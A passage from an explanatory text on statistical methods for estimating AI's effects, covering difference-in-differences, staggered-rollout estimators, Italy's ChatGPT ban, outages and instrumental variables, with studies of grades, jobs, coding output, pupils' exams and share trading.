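Grades run from 0 to 4, and the step from a B to a B+ is 0.3 points. If a share λ of the pandemic's effect persisted, the estimate is about 0.010 + 0.06λ, so half persistence gives 0.04. Only the estimate at full persistence is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that they found no robust evidence that ChatGPT raised grades. Igor Chirikov's earlier study of a public university in Texas found a rise of 0.12 points in fully exposed courses. The new estimates are lower, but the effect could still have been the same at both universities.

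Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also say that their results exclude increases above 0.11 points. That holds only if the trends were parallel, and their own checks show how little the data can say about that. A steady drift of 0.013 points per semester between the two kinds of course would have biased the estimate by 0.12 points, as much as Chirikov's whole effect. The check on earlier trends had only a 50% chance of detecting it. The ranges that Rambachan and Roth's method gives are similarly sobering:

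| Assumption about trends | 95% range for the average effect on grades |
|---|---|
| Parallel | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| Diverging in a straight line at any speed | −0.12 to 0.06 |
| Diverging by up to the largest departure before the pandemic | −0.53 to 0.58 |

The last range includes a rise of almost two steps on the grading scale and a fall of nearly the same size. The study is good evidence against a large, obvious jump in grades, but weak evidence that the effect is exactly zero.

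The comparison group was also small. Only nine courses had no unsupervised work in 2019, so the study mostly compares courses with more of it to courses with less. Some instructors may also grade on a curve, so their students could hand in much better work with AI without any change in the average grade.

### AI-exposed jobs before ChatGPT

Researchers have most often used this design to study whether AI is taking people's jobs. They compare occupations with many tasks that a language model could speed up to occupations with few, before and after November 2022. The timing of the change in unemployment weakens the evidence that AI caused it.

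*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of unemployment in 22 groups of occupations from American unemployment insurance claims between January 2015 and October 2025. Exposure to AI ranged from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics. People in highly exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk of unemployment. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off after the release.

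The researchers also estimated the break dates from the data, which avoids the problem in the cybercrime study. They split occupations into five groups by exposure and looked for sudden changes in each group's unemployment risk. All five had a break in April 2022. The three most exposed groups also had one between April and June 2023, but their risk flattened or fell at that point.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues show that accounting for this rise changes the estimated effect of exposure on unemployment risk. Using a model without an interaction between exposure and interest rates, they estimated that unemployment risk after ChatGPT rose about 82% more in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one, a highly significant result. When they added the interaction, the estimate turned negative and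 was no longer significant.

A comparison group didn't solve the problem because the event affected the two groups differently, and difference-in-differences only removes shocks that change both groups equally. Higher interest rates may hurt software companies more than builders, in which case computing jobs would have suffered more than construction jobs even without AI. Frank and colleagues list other shocks that could have hit the same occupations, including the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for American companies.

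The interest-rate model doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Rates had been above 3% in only two months before the release and stayed high for much of the period after it, so the data can barely separate the effect of high rates from that of ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the interest-rate estimate as causal. Their finding about timing is stronger, since ChatGPT can't have caused a deterioration that began before it existed. An earlier AI tool is also an unlikely cause. GitHub Copilot became publicly available only in June 2022 and would not explain similar increases in legal and office work.

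Unemployment claims also miss many new graduates, who often can't claim, and several studies suggest that AI has affected young workers most. Frank and colleagues therefore examined LinkedIn profiles and found that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT. However, a payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, with data up to mid-2026, estimates that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is about 19% below what it would otherwise have been. That gap remains after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates, although it has widened gradually rather than opening suddenly in November 2022. Frank and colleagues think part of it reflects a weak market for graduates generally. Frank is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which helped fund the research, and Microsoft has an interest in the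 answer.

If employers respond to what AI can do, its effect on employment should be gradual, because models have improved continuously. Employers may also stop hiring in anticipation of better models, in which case the effect would begin before the release. Either pattern makes November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, a poor dividing line. Comparing employment before and after that month could confuse the effects of ChatGPT with those of 2022's interest rates, and looking only for a sudden jump that month could miss job losses that build up over several years.

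## Staggered rollouts and voluntary adoption

Many AI tools spread more gradually than ChatGPT did. Employers switch a tool on for one team at a time, and people who adopt a tool on their own start on different dates. Researchers can compare people who have just got the AI with people who will get it later, if the parallel trends assumption holds.

Economists usually present such data as an event study. They count time from the month each person got the AI, which they label month 0, then average the estimated effects at each distance from that month. Estimates for the months before month 0 should be close to zero, and later estimates show how the effect builds up or fades.

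### How the usual regression goes wrong

For many years, researchers estimated such effects with a two-way fixed-effects regression. It resembles the exposure model for ChatGPT's release, except that each team either has the AI or doesn't:

Outcome = team's usual level + month's usual level + β × (1 if the team has the AI, otherwise 0) + random variation

Suppose two customer-support teams would each resolve 100 tickets a day without AI. The early team gets an AI tool in month 2 and the late team gets it in month 3. The tool adds 10 tickets a day in a team's first month of use and 40 in its second, as staff learn to use it.

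| Tickets per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| Late team | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The gains are 10, 40 and 10 tickets, an average of 20. But the regression gives β = −5, which would mean the tool made the teams slower.

In this example, β is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates. Between months 1 and 2, the early team's output rose by 10 while the late team's stayed the same, which gives the correct estimate of 10. Between months 2 and 3, the regression uses the early team as the comparison group, although it already has the tool. The late team's output rose by 10 and the early team's rose by 30, so the estimate is 10 − 30 = −20. β is therefore (10 − 20) / 2 = −5.

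The early team's rise of 30 came from the tool, but the regression treats it as the trend the late team would have followed without AI. If the effect had stayed at 10, the early team would have remained at 110 in month 3 and the regression estimate would have been correct. The effect of AI is unlikely to stay constant, because users learn and models improve. Andrew Goodman-Bacon proved in 2021 that, however many groups there are, the regression estimate is always a weighted average of pairwise comparisons like the one between these two teams.

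### Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator

In 2021, Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published an estimator that never uses people who already have the treatment as a comparison group. It calculates a separate effect for each group of people who started in the same period g, in each later period t:

ATT(g, t) = group g's average change from period g − 1 to period t − the average change over the same periods among people who still don't have the AI in period t

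The early team's average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) in month 2 is 10 − 0 = 10. There is no estimate for month 3, because by then the late team also has the tool and nobody is left to compare with.

A third team that never gets the tool and stays at 100 tickets would provide the missing comparison, and the estimator would then recover all three effects, 10, 40 and 10. The analyst could average them to 20, or arrange them as an event study, with a gain of 10 in month 0 and 40 in month 1. The two-way regression on the same three teams gives 10, because it happens to put no weight on the early team's gain of 40.

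Callaway and Sant'Anna's method still requires parallel trends. Analysts can relax the assumption slightly by comparing only people with similar recorded characteristics, or by allowing for people who change their behaviour a month or two before they officially start. But no estimator can make the date of adoption unrelated to what else was happening in a person's life, so a study's credibility depends heavily on who chose the date.

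### When the employer sets the dates

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of a staggered AI rollout, analysed data on 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company introduced an assistant that followed agents' text chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents got access at different dates, mostly over the winter of 2020–21, so the study could use those still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the assistant.

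Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster, with a small drop in quality. The often-quoted 34% gain for novices comes from the 2023 working paper, which reported an average gain of 14%.

Support agents in this company could not choose to get the assistant early, for example because they expected a busy month. This removes much, but not all, of the selection bias found in studies of voluntary use. A company might start with its strongest teams, or with teams whose results were slipping, and either choice could violate parallel trends. Agents were free to ignore the assistant's suggestions, so the 15% is the effect of having access to it.

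### Developers who choose their own dates

People tend to take up a coding tool when they are about to write a lot of code, so their output would often have risen anyway. Economists call this activity bias. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tried to correct for this bias in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They dated adoption using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of its Copilot tools.

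One study matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted code for review on the same calendar day one year earlier, so both were busy at the time. Going back a year keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group, since someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately. But anything else that changed for developers from one year to the next could look like an effect of AI.

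The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

| Type of tool | Lines of code | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines | 228% | 36% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that work under the developer's supervision | 741% | 109% | 26% | 20% |
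| Agents that work on their own | 658% | 34% | 14% | – |
| All three added together, rounded | 1,630% | 180% | 50% | 30% |

The study estimates that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents as well, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. These totals add together effects on different people. The autocomplete adopters of 2022 averaged about 18 commits a week beforehand, compared with about 6 for the later adopters of agents. The 180% is therefore a projection for someone who went from no AI to all three kinds of tool, and the study did not follow anyone through that full change.

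These figures, like METR's 19% slowdown, are averages of percentage changes, so the least active developers count as much as the most active. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits, compared with 109% for the average developer.

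The gains shrink at each step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release, which limits how much of the extra code turns into products. AI may also write longer code for the same job, in which case part of the rise in lines does not reflect more output. The researchers found more new apps in several online stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The 20% rise in releases may not apply widely, since it was 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code but close to zero for the other two supervised tools they could examine separately.

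Analysts of misuse must also choose which outcome to measure. A study that counted the scam messages criminals write with AI could find a large uplift even if the money they stole barely changed.

To gauge how much activity bias remained, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro or started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, also had a burst of activity. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were up 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers count as no effect, and 23% for Docker. Both are far below the 109% for supervised agents, so ordinary activity bias probably explains only a small part of that result. It could explain more if people who adopt a coding agent typically have bigger plans than people who adopt Docker.

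### A new tool for a new project

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026), a study of Claude Code, shows why such plans are hard to rule out. Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude to the commits it helps write, and Quispe and Xu dated adoption for 5,346 developers by each one's first such commit. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator to compare developers who started between April and September 2025 with later adopters who had not yet started.

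Before adoption, the early group used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month in their public code. The number rose by 2.5 in the month of adoption, and was up by 1.2 one month later and 0.7 two months later. Estimates for later months are much less certain because the comparison group shrinks over time. The estimate for the month of adoption is based on 3,823 developers, and the estimate for seven months later is based on 37.

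The researchers then gave every developer a false adoption date twelve months before the real one and discarded all data from the real date onwards. The estimated effect on the number of languages was 0.003. This placebo test makes it unlikely that the early adopters were already following a different trend, or that the method finds effects where there are none.

But testing a false adoption date a year earlier can't detect something that happened in the same month as the real adoption. Suppose a developer who knows only Python decides to build an app in Rust. She installs Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust, so her first commit with Claude and her first commit in Rust appear together. Without Claude Code, she might have written the app anyway with an ordinary chatbot, in which case the tool had no effect on the number of languages she used. She had no such project a year earlier, so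 the test would show no effect at the false date.

Quispe and Xu point out that their results fit this explanation, because the effect is largest in the month of adoption and developers were already becoming more active the month before. When they excluded commits credited to Claude, the number of languages still rose by 1.7, so the increase is not just the agent's own output. But this check doesn't rule out the explanation, since someone starting a Rust project would write some of the Rust herself, whatever had prompted the project.

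They therefore describe their estimates as associations. To make a causal claim, they write, researchers would need something outside developers' control that changed who used Claude Code, such as a free version released in some regions before others, a price change, or an eligibility cut-off for subscriptions that institutions provide. The same problem would affect a study of fraud. A scammer who opens a chatbot account because he is about to launch a campaign will steal more in the following weeks, even if the chatbot contributes nothing.

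### Pupils who use AI for homework

People can adopt AI when they get bad news as well as when they start new projects. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one county in central China over 30 months. In June 2025 the pupils reported when they had first used generative AI, after their teachers had told them to check their account registration dates. By then about 80% had used it. The study compared changes in adopters' marks with those of pupils who never adopted, again using Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

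| Outcome, 6 to 10 months after a pupil first used AI | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment (64 minutes beforehand) | −19 minutes |
| Scores in monthly closed-book exams | −20% |

The fall in exam scores took about six months to develop, so the choice of estimator mattered. A two-way fixed-effects regression gave a similar figure for months 6 to 10 but a smaller average over all the months after adoption. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, scores fell by 24% in high school entrance exams and 18% in college entrance exams. Those estimates are less certain, because the data cover each entrance exam only once or twice.

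A pupil might start using AI because he has lost interest in school. He would hand his homework to a chatbot and also stop revising, so his exam scores would fall even if the chatbot did no harm. If the loss of interest began in the month of adoption, the adopters' scores could still have moved in parallel with everyone else's beforehand. It could also explain why heavier users' scores fell more, since the least interested pupils would probably use AI most.

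Strömberg and colleagues reply that a shock of this size is very rare among pupils who don't use AI. Only five of these pupils had their average scores fall by more than 20% over six months. If a sudden loss of interest often did so much damage, many more of them should have had such a fall. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 is especially useful, because hardly any pupils used AI then.

That is a good argument against falling motivation being the whole explanation, because the 20% is an average over thousands of adopters, but falling motivation could still explain part of the drop. If adopters would have lost enough interest to lower their scores by 5% without AI, the effect of AI would be about 15%. The estimate should, however, include the harm when AI itself reduces motivation, for example when a pupil stops trying once he discovers that a chatbot can do his homework.

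Data on the whole county could help to separate these possibilities. The estimates imply that AI had lowered the average exam score of all pupils by 9.9% by June 2025, but that figure is the estimated effect on adopters multiplied by the share of pupils who adopted AI. If AI use were only a symptom of lost interest, the county's average should have changed little relative to similar counties where fewer pupils used AI. Comparing these counties' results in the provincial entrance exams would test this without needing to know why individual pupils adopted AI.

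Randomised trials offer some support too. In a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils, an AI tutor that gave direct answers lowered their scores in a later closed-book maths exam by 17%. But in a July 2026 trial by Reyes, access to AI raised undergraduates' test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were still there a week later. How students use AI may explain much of the difference. In China, AI users got similar exam scores to non-users who spent as long on their homework, but 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than almost any pupil without it.

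### When users' gains are other people's losses

All of these comparisons assume that the AI does not affect the comparison group. Spillovers break that assumption, especially when people compete for something limited, such as jobs, and can make the measured gap too large or too small.

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short remote jobs, launched an AI tool that writes cover letters. Only members on its more expensive plans could use the tool, and employers could not tell which letters it had written. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without access before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the comparison had to allow for the possibility that GPT-4 had affected the two groups differently.

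Access to the tool raised the chance that an application led to a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. Using it raised the chance by 3.56 points, about half the earlier callback rate of 7.02%. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, and the effect faded after two months.

If those callbacks came at other workers' expense, the comparison group did worse than it would have done without the tool, and difference-in-differences adds its loss to the users' gain:

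Measured gap = gain to people with access + loss to people without access

Cui and colleagues simulated a market of this kind and found that workers with access became more likely to be hired, while those without it became less likely. In the real data they found no change in overall interviewing or hiring, though they consider this result preliminary.

Suppose the total number of callbacks stayed the same. Workers with access sent 84.9% of the applications, so a small rise in their callback rate would require a much larger fall in the rate for the remaining 15.1%. The gap of 0.43 points would consist of a gain of about 0.06 points for workers with access and a loss of about 0.37 points for those without, so most of the tool's apparent benefit would be harm to the people who could not use it.

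Employers also adapted after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job description and whether it earned a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews. A good letter had become weaker evidence that its writer was a good worker, which could also hurt applicants who wrote theirs without help.

Spillovers can also shrink the measured gap, for instance if support agents without the assistant copy their colleagues' better replies. In the Chinese schools, Strömberg and colleagues checked whether the marks of pupils who never used AI changed as more of their classmates adopted it, and found no significant relationship.

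Fraud could involve both kinds of spillover. If scammers with AI reach victims whom other scammers would otherwise have robbed, comparing the two groups will overstate the extra money stolen. The comparison will understate it if scammers with AI sell AI-written scripts to those without. Comparing whole markets with more and less access to AI avoids both errors, because it counts all the money stolen in each market, whichever criminals take it. Separate markets are easier to find for local jobs than for online fraud, where a gang in one country can target victims in many others.

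## Bans, leaks and outages

People who choose when to adopt AI may be starting a new project or losing interest in school at the same time, and analysts usually cannot tell. A ban, a leak or an outage changes access at a time users did not choose. If its cause is also unrelated to how users would otherwise have fared, the event is a natural experiment. Analysts can then compare outcomes before and after the event, or compare affected people with similar people elsewhere.

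Bans, leaks and outages show what happens when people suddenly lose or gain a tool, which may differ from the effect of having had it for years. Suppose a support worker resolves 100 tickets a day without AI and 110 with it, but after a year of relying on it can resolve only 95 alone. An outage would show a loss of 15 tickets, although the AI had raised her output by only 10. An interruption can also hide an effect, because a scammer can keep using saved AI-written scripts while the chatbot is down. People may also postpone some work until the tool comes back.

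A ban affects even people who would never have agreed to join a trial like the one in which Zhao and colleagues paid volunteers to give up AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. The authority's reasons were unrelated to how much code Italians were writing, so two studies used the ban to study programmers on GitHub. Both applied difference-in-differences, with developers in nearby countries as the comparison group. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers a few days on either side of the ban, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) follows developers for 16 weeks.

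| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban, four after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Outcome | Whether a developer produced anything that day | Number of contributions that week |
| Effect on all developers | +0.6 points (average 23.1%) | −6.4% |
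| Effect on newer accounts | +1.9 points (average 23.4%) | −15.2% |
| Effect on older accounts | −0.8 points (average 22.9%) | +0.4% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found no systematic loss for experienced developers during the ChatGPT ban, apart from a small fall in routine work such as closing bug reports. Novices became more likely to produce something. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code whose faults they couldn't recognise, but acknowledge that it may simply have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that novices lost the most and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

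Kreitmeir and Raschky had also reached a different conclusion in the first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They reported a sizable but short-lived fall in output, which they thought ended when Italians found ways around the block.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier study's short window, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. But they found an even larger fall, 8.7%, in their own data for the first week of the ban. That week includes all four of Kreitmeir and Raschky's post-ban days, so the length of the window can't explain the gap.

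The choice of outcome explains more of the difference between the results. Suppose 23 of 100 developers are active on a normal day and make six contributions each, or 138 in total. During a ban, 25 are active but make only five each, or 125. The share of active developers has risen by 9% and the number of contributions has fallen by 9%, so both results could be true if the most prolific developers cut back. Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted contributions and found that novices' output still rose by about 4%, but they used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of prolific developers.

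The comparison countries probably matter less. Both studies include France, and Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they dropped each of their three countries in turn.

Easter, on 9 April, is a bigger problem. Kreitmeir and Raschky excluded Good Friday, but their last day, 6 April, was a public holiday in most of Spain. They also repeated their analysis for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and found that Italian novices' chance of producing something rose by 1.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.9 points during the ban. They were reassured that the 2022 estimate was not statistically significant, but its standard error is 1.7 points, so it does not rule out that Easter produced most of the 2023 result.

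Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days in each country, which accounts for public holidays but not the extra days people take off around them. The clearest falls came in the week before Easter (7.9%) and in the fourth week (7.4%), which included Italy's Liberation Day on Tuesday 25 April. In the two weeks between, output was only 2.9% and 0.7% lower. Italian output had also been drifting down relative to the comparison group since February, although none of the weekly gaps before the ban was statistically significant. Comparing the ban with only the four weeks before it, instead of eight, would reduce the estimated loss from 6.4% to about 4%.

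Output returned to within 1% of its earlier level after the ban, which is better evidence of a real loss. The end of a ban gives analysts a second test, because any other cause of the drop would have had to disappear at about the same time. Activities such as reviewing other people's code, another of Bonabi's outcomes, did not change significantly during the ban but rose to 9.6% above their pre-ban level once it ended. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for this work, but Italians had also had ChatGPT before the ban, so something else probably changed in Italy relative to France and Portugal.

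Both studies treat tens of thousands of developers as independent evidence, although only one country had a ban. Anything else that happened in Italy in those weeks would look like an effect of the ban, and the standard errors don't account for it. Kreitmeir and Raschky's strongest result is a 1.2-point rise in novices' merge ratio, the share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted. It was the novices' only gain in output or quality that remained significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many outcomes. But using a false ban date one week earlier gives a statistically significant 0.7-point fall in the ratio for Italian developers as a whole. Some of the later rise may therefore have been a rebound from an unusually bad week rather than an effect of the ban.

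A modest loss is more plausible than a gain, because Bonabi and colleagues had a longer baseline and could observe the recovery. But Italy's output relative to its neighbours moves by several percent for other reasons, so one four-week ban can't show how large the loss was.

### Evasion and substitution

Many Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google's index of search interest in VPNs rose by 52 points in Italy on the first working day of the ban, then faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges rose by about 9%. Tor is a network that hides a user's location, and bridges are unlisted entry points to it that are harder to block. The search data suggest that people started looking for a way around the ban immediately, although Bonabi and colleagues thought evasion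 would be minimal in the first week.

Evasion of a ban shrinks the estimate, as contamination does in a trial. If 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and half of them evaded the ban, only 15% would have stopped using it. An average fall in output of 6.4% across all developers would then mean that those who stopped lost about 43% of their output each. If nobody had evaded the ban, each user would have lost about 21%. Losses that large seem doubtful for a 2023 chatbot, so either many more developers used ChatGPT or the 6.4% is too high.

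The people who evade a ban are likely to be those who value the tool most. The ban therefore measures the effect on people who used ChatGPT but would not seek out a VPN. Criminals who routinely hide their location would barely be affected, so a national ban could leave fraud unchanged even if AI helps fraudsters a great deal.

Developers could also switch tools. GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy, and Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude did too. Bonabi and colleagues persuasively disagree, noting that Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023 and Claude did not until May 2024. They also found that output fell by 5.2% for projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% for projects in other languages. They consider the two declines similar and conclude that few developers switched. But switching would make output fall less in the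 supported languages, as it did, and the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

Evasion and substitution can't explain the disagreement over the first week, because both teams studied the same country on the same days. But they may have led both teams to underestimate the effect of losing AI altogether.

### The leak of an image model

On 3 October 2022, the subscription service NovelAI launched a tool that drew anime-style pictures from typed keywords. Three days later, hackers published the model and its training code, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission drawings from freelance artists. Restrictions on foreign services had left people in China with almost no access to image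 generators, and the leak gave them free access within days.

The researchers analysed 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared orders for full-body drawings of anime characters, which the model did well, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it unlikely to draw well. They report that the leak cut the average price of character drawings by 64% and raised the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%. These figures are changes in logarithms, which approximate percentages only when the changes are small. If they were ordinary percentages, revenue would have fallen by 20%, since 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80. In ordinary percentages, the price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

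Most of the new orders were for personal use. These tend to be cheaper and pulled the average price down, so customers did not necessarily pay half as much for the same drawing. The average price of commercial orders fell by only about 9%. Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97% of the orders after it, which suggests that newcomers using the model did not take over the market. However, the order records do not show which artists used the model.

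The analysis compares just two kinds of drawing, one affected by the leak and one used as a comparison. The standard errors are almost exactly zero as an artefact of this design, so the reported statistical significance means little. If a popular new game had increased demand for character drawings that autumn, the analysis would have attributed that increase to the leak. Customers who switched from wallpapers to characters would also have inflated the estimate. These problems are unlikely to explain all of a 235% increase, but the true effect could be much smaller.

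Italy's regulator could lift its ban, but nobody can withdraw a leaked model once people have copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Analysts therefore can't check whether outcomes return to normal when access ends. The comparison group may also become less suitable as people adapt the model to draw other things. But because a leak lasts, analysts can use it to study effects that take months to develop. A provider can ban a scammer's account or refuse his requests, but it can't control a leaked copy on his own computer, so an estimate of what criminals lose during an outage would be a poor guide to what they would gain from a leak.

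### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Most outages last minutes or hours, so they are suited to studying outcomes that are recorded almost continuously. If a 100-minute outage reduced scam messages by 10%, the day's total would fall by only 0.7%, and victims might not complain for weeks. Stock exchanges, by contrast, record the time of every trade to a fraction of a second.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that American investors traded less when ChatGPT was down. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the authors' university, that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Volume fell more for companies with news just before or during an outage, when investors have most to read. This pattern makes the AI explanation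 more convincing, because a general lull in the market would not obviously produce it.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies private investors' trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted from 16 to 390 minutes. It compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This matched-window design removes fixed differences between companies and the daily pattern of trading, which is busiest near the opening and the close. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages and their number of trades by 6.3%.

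The five days before an outage can differ from normal trading days. ChatGPT failed on 20 March 2023, and its comparison days fell in the week of 13 March, just after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when trading was exceptionally heavy. Trading would probably have been quieter on 20 March even if ChatGPT had worked. This is only one of 21 outages, and the results held when He excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, but neither exclusion covers the bank's collapse.

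He also ran a placebo test in which he moved each outage one day earlier. Neither estimate was significant, but the one for the number of trades was close (t = −1.64, compared with −2.40 for the real outages), so trading may already have been somewhat low before some outages began. The data contain 1.56 million observations but only 21 outages, so a few unusual days can strongly affect the estimates.

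Both studies found that trades moved prices less during outages, but they explain this differently. Cheng and colleagues infer that informed trading fell, and that ChatGPT normally helps prices reflect companies' real value. He, who wrote the other study, infers that ChatGPT normally leads private investors to overreact in the same direction at once, and that the market calms down without it. Her review of earlier research mentions a study of the Italian ban in which losing ChatGPT made investors' holdings more alike, which fits poorly with her explanation. An outage can show that access to ChatGPT changes trading, but not what investors asked or why they traded.

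### When outages happen and what else they stop

An outage is a natural experiment only if its timing is unrelated to the outcome. He found published causes for 11 of her 21 outages, including software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none had any plausible connection with the stock market. The causes of the other ten are unknown.

For other outcomes, the timing of outages is a greater concern, because AI services tend to fail when demand is high. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis by Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Ookla counted days on which reports about one of four major AI services exceeded ten times that service's usual number, and found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and its disruptions clustered around surges in demand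 and the release of new models.

If outages happen on busy days, the comparison understates the effect of losing AI. Suppose developers would have written 5% more code than usual on an outage day, but losing AI reduced their output by 6%. Their output would be about 1% below that of an ordinary day, and the analyst would conclude that AI had little effect. Outages around a model launch create a different problem, because people are working with the old model on the days before the outage and trying out the new one on the days after.

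Users can also switch to a rival service. In early 2023 someone who lost ChatGPT had few alternatives, so an outage allowed a comparison between AI and something close to no AI. Someone who loses it in 2026 can open Claude or Gemini, so the same design measures only the advantage of a preferred model over the next best one. He regards her estimates as a lower bound for this reason. She tried to repeat the analysis with outages at rival companies but could not find reliable records of them. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that Lu, Xu and Vulicevic used outages at all three providers in a March 2026 paper on how share prices react to news. Simultaneous outages at several services would come closer to removing AI altogether.

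Those moments often have a shared cause, such as a cloud failure, that disrupts more than AI. ICTbusiness reports that a failure of Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 fault reports in the United States, and that a failure of Microsoft's nine days later led to nearly 96,000. If a failure also disrupts other tools people use for work, attributing all the lost work to the missing AI violates the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the event affects the outcome only through AI use.

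Two incidents in the same week show the difference. GitHub's report on its January failures (GitHub, 2026) describes a configuration error during a model update that disrupted Copilot's chat features from 09:25 to 10:11 UTC on the 13th. It lists no fault in the rest of the site. Two days later, an upgrade to GitHub's data stores slowed or blocked pull requests (proposed code changes), bug reports, automated tests and logins for an hour and 40 minutes. Developers who submitted less code on the 15th might have been unable to reach the site, whether or not they used AI.

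The Copilot outage is the better natural experiment, but it is still a weak one. On average 18% of requests failed, although the rate briefly reached 100%. If Copilot makes developers 20% more productive and they lose that benefit on 18% of their work, their output falls by 3% for 46 minutes. The outage came in the European morning, when most American developers were asleep, and developers who were working could have used another chatbot. The effect of a single outage like this would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in how much code people submit, so a study would have to pool many outages and exclude any that also affected GitHub itself.

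## Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that shifts AI use, such as a ban, a lottery for access or an employer's policy. It isolates the part of use that people did not choose for themselves. A simple case is dividing the fall in Italian developers' output by the share who stopped using ChatGPT during Italy's ban.

### From the access effect to the use effect

Suppose a company gives a random half of its staff access to an AI tool. In the half without access, 20% use AI anyway through personal accounts. In the half with access, 60% use it, and the average performance score is 2 points higher.

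Effect of use = effect of the instrument on the outcome ÷ effect of the instrument on use = 2 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 points

The 2-point gain is an average over everybody, but access changed the behaviour of only 40 people in every 100. If the other 60 scored the same as they would have without access, those 40 must have gained 5 points on average to raise the overall average by 2.

Analysts usually calculate the ratio with two regressions, a procedure called two-stage least squares. The first regression predicts each person's AI use from the instrument, and the second relates the outcome to that predicted use. With one instrument and no control variables, the result equals the ratio above. Analysts can also add controls to the regressions, such as the week or the worker's past output.

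### Compliers

The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 what the ratio measures when AI helps some people more than others. In 1996, with Donald Rubin, they sorted people by how they would respond to the instrument:

| Group | Uses AI without access | Uses AI with access | Share in the example | Contribution to the 2-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | Yes | Yes | 20% | 0 |
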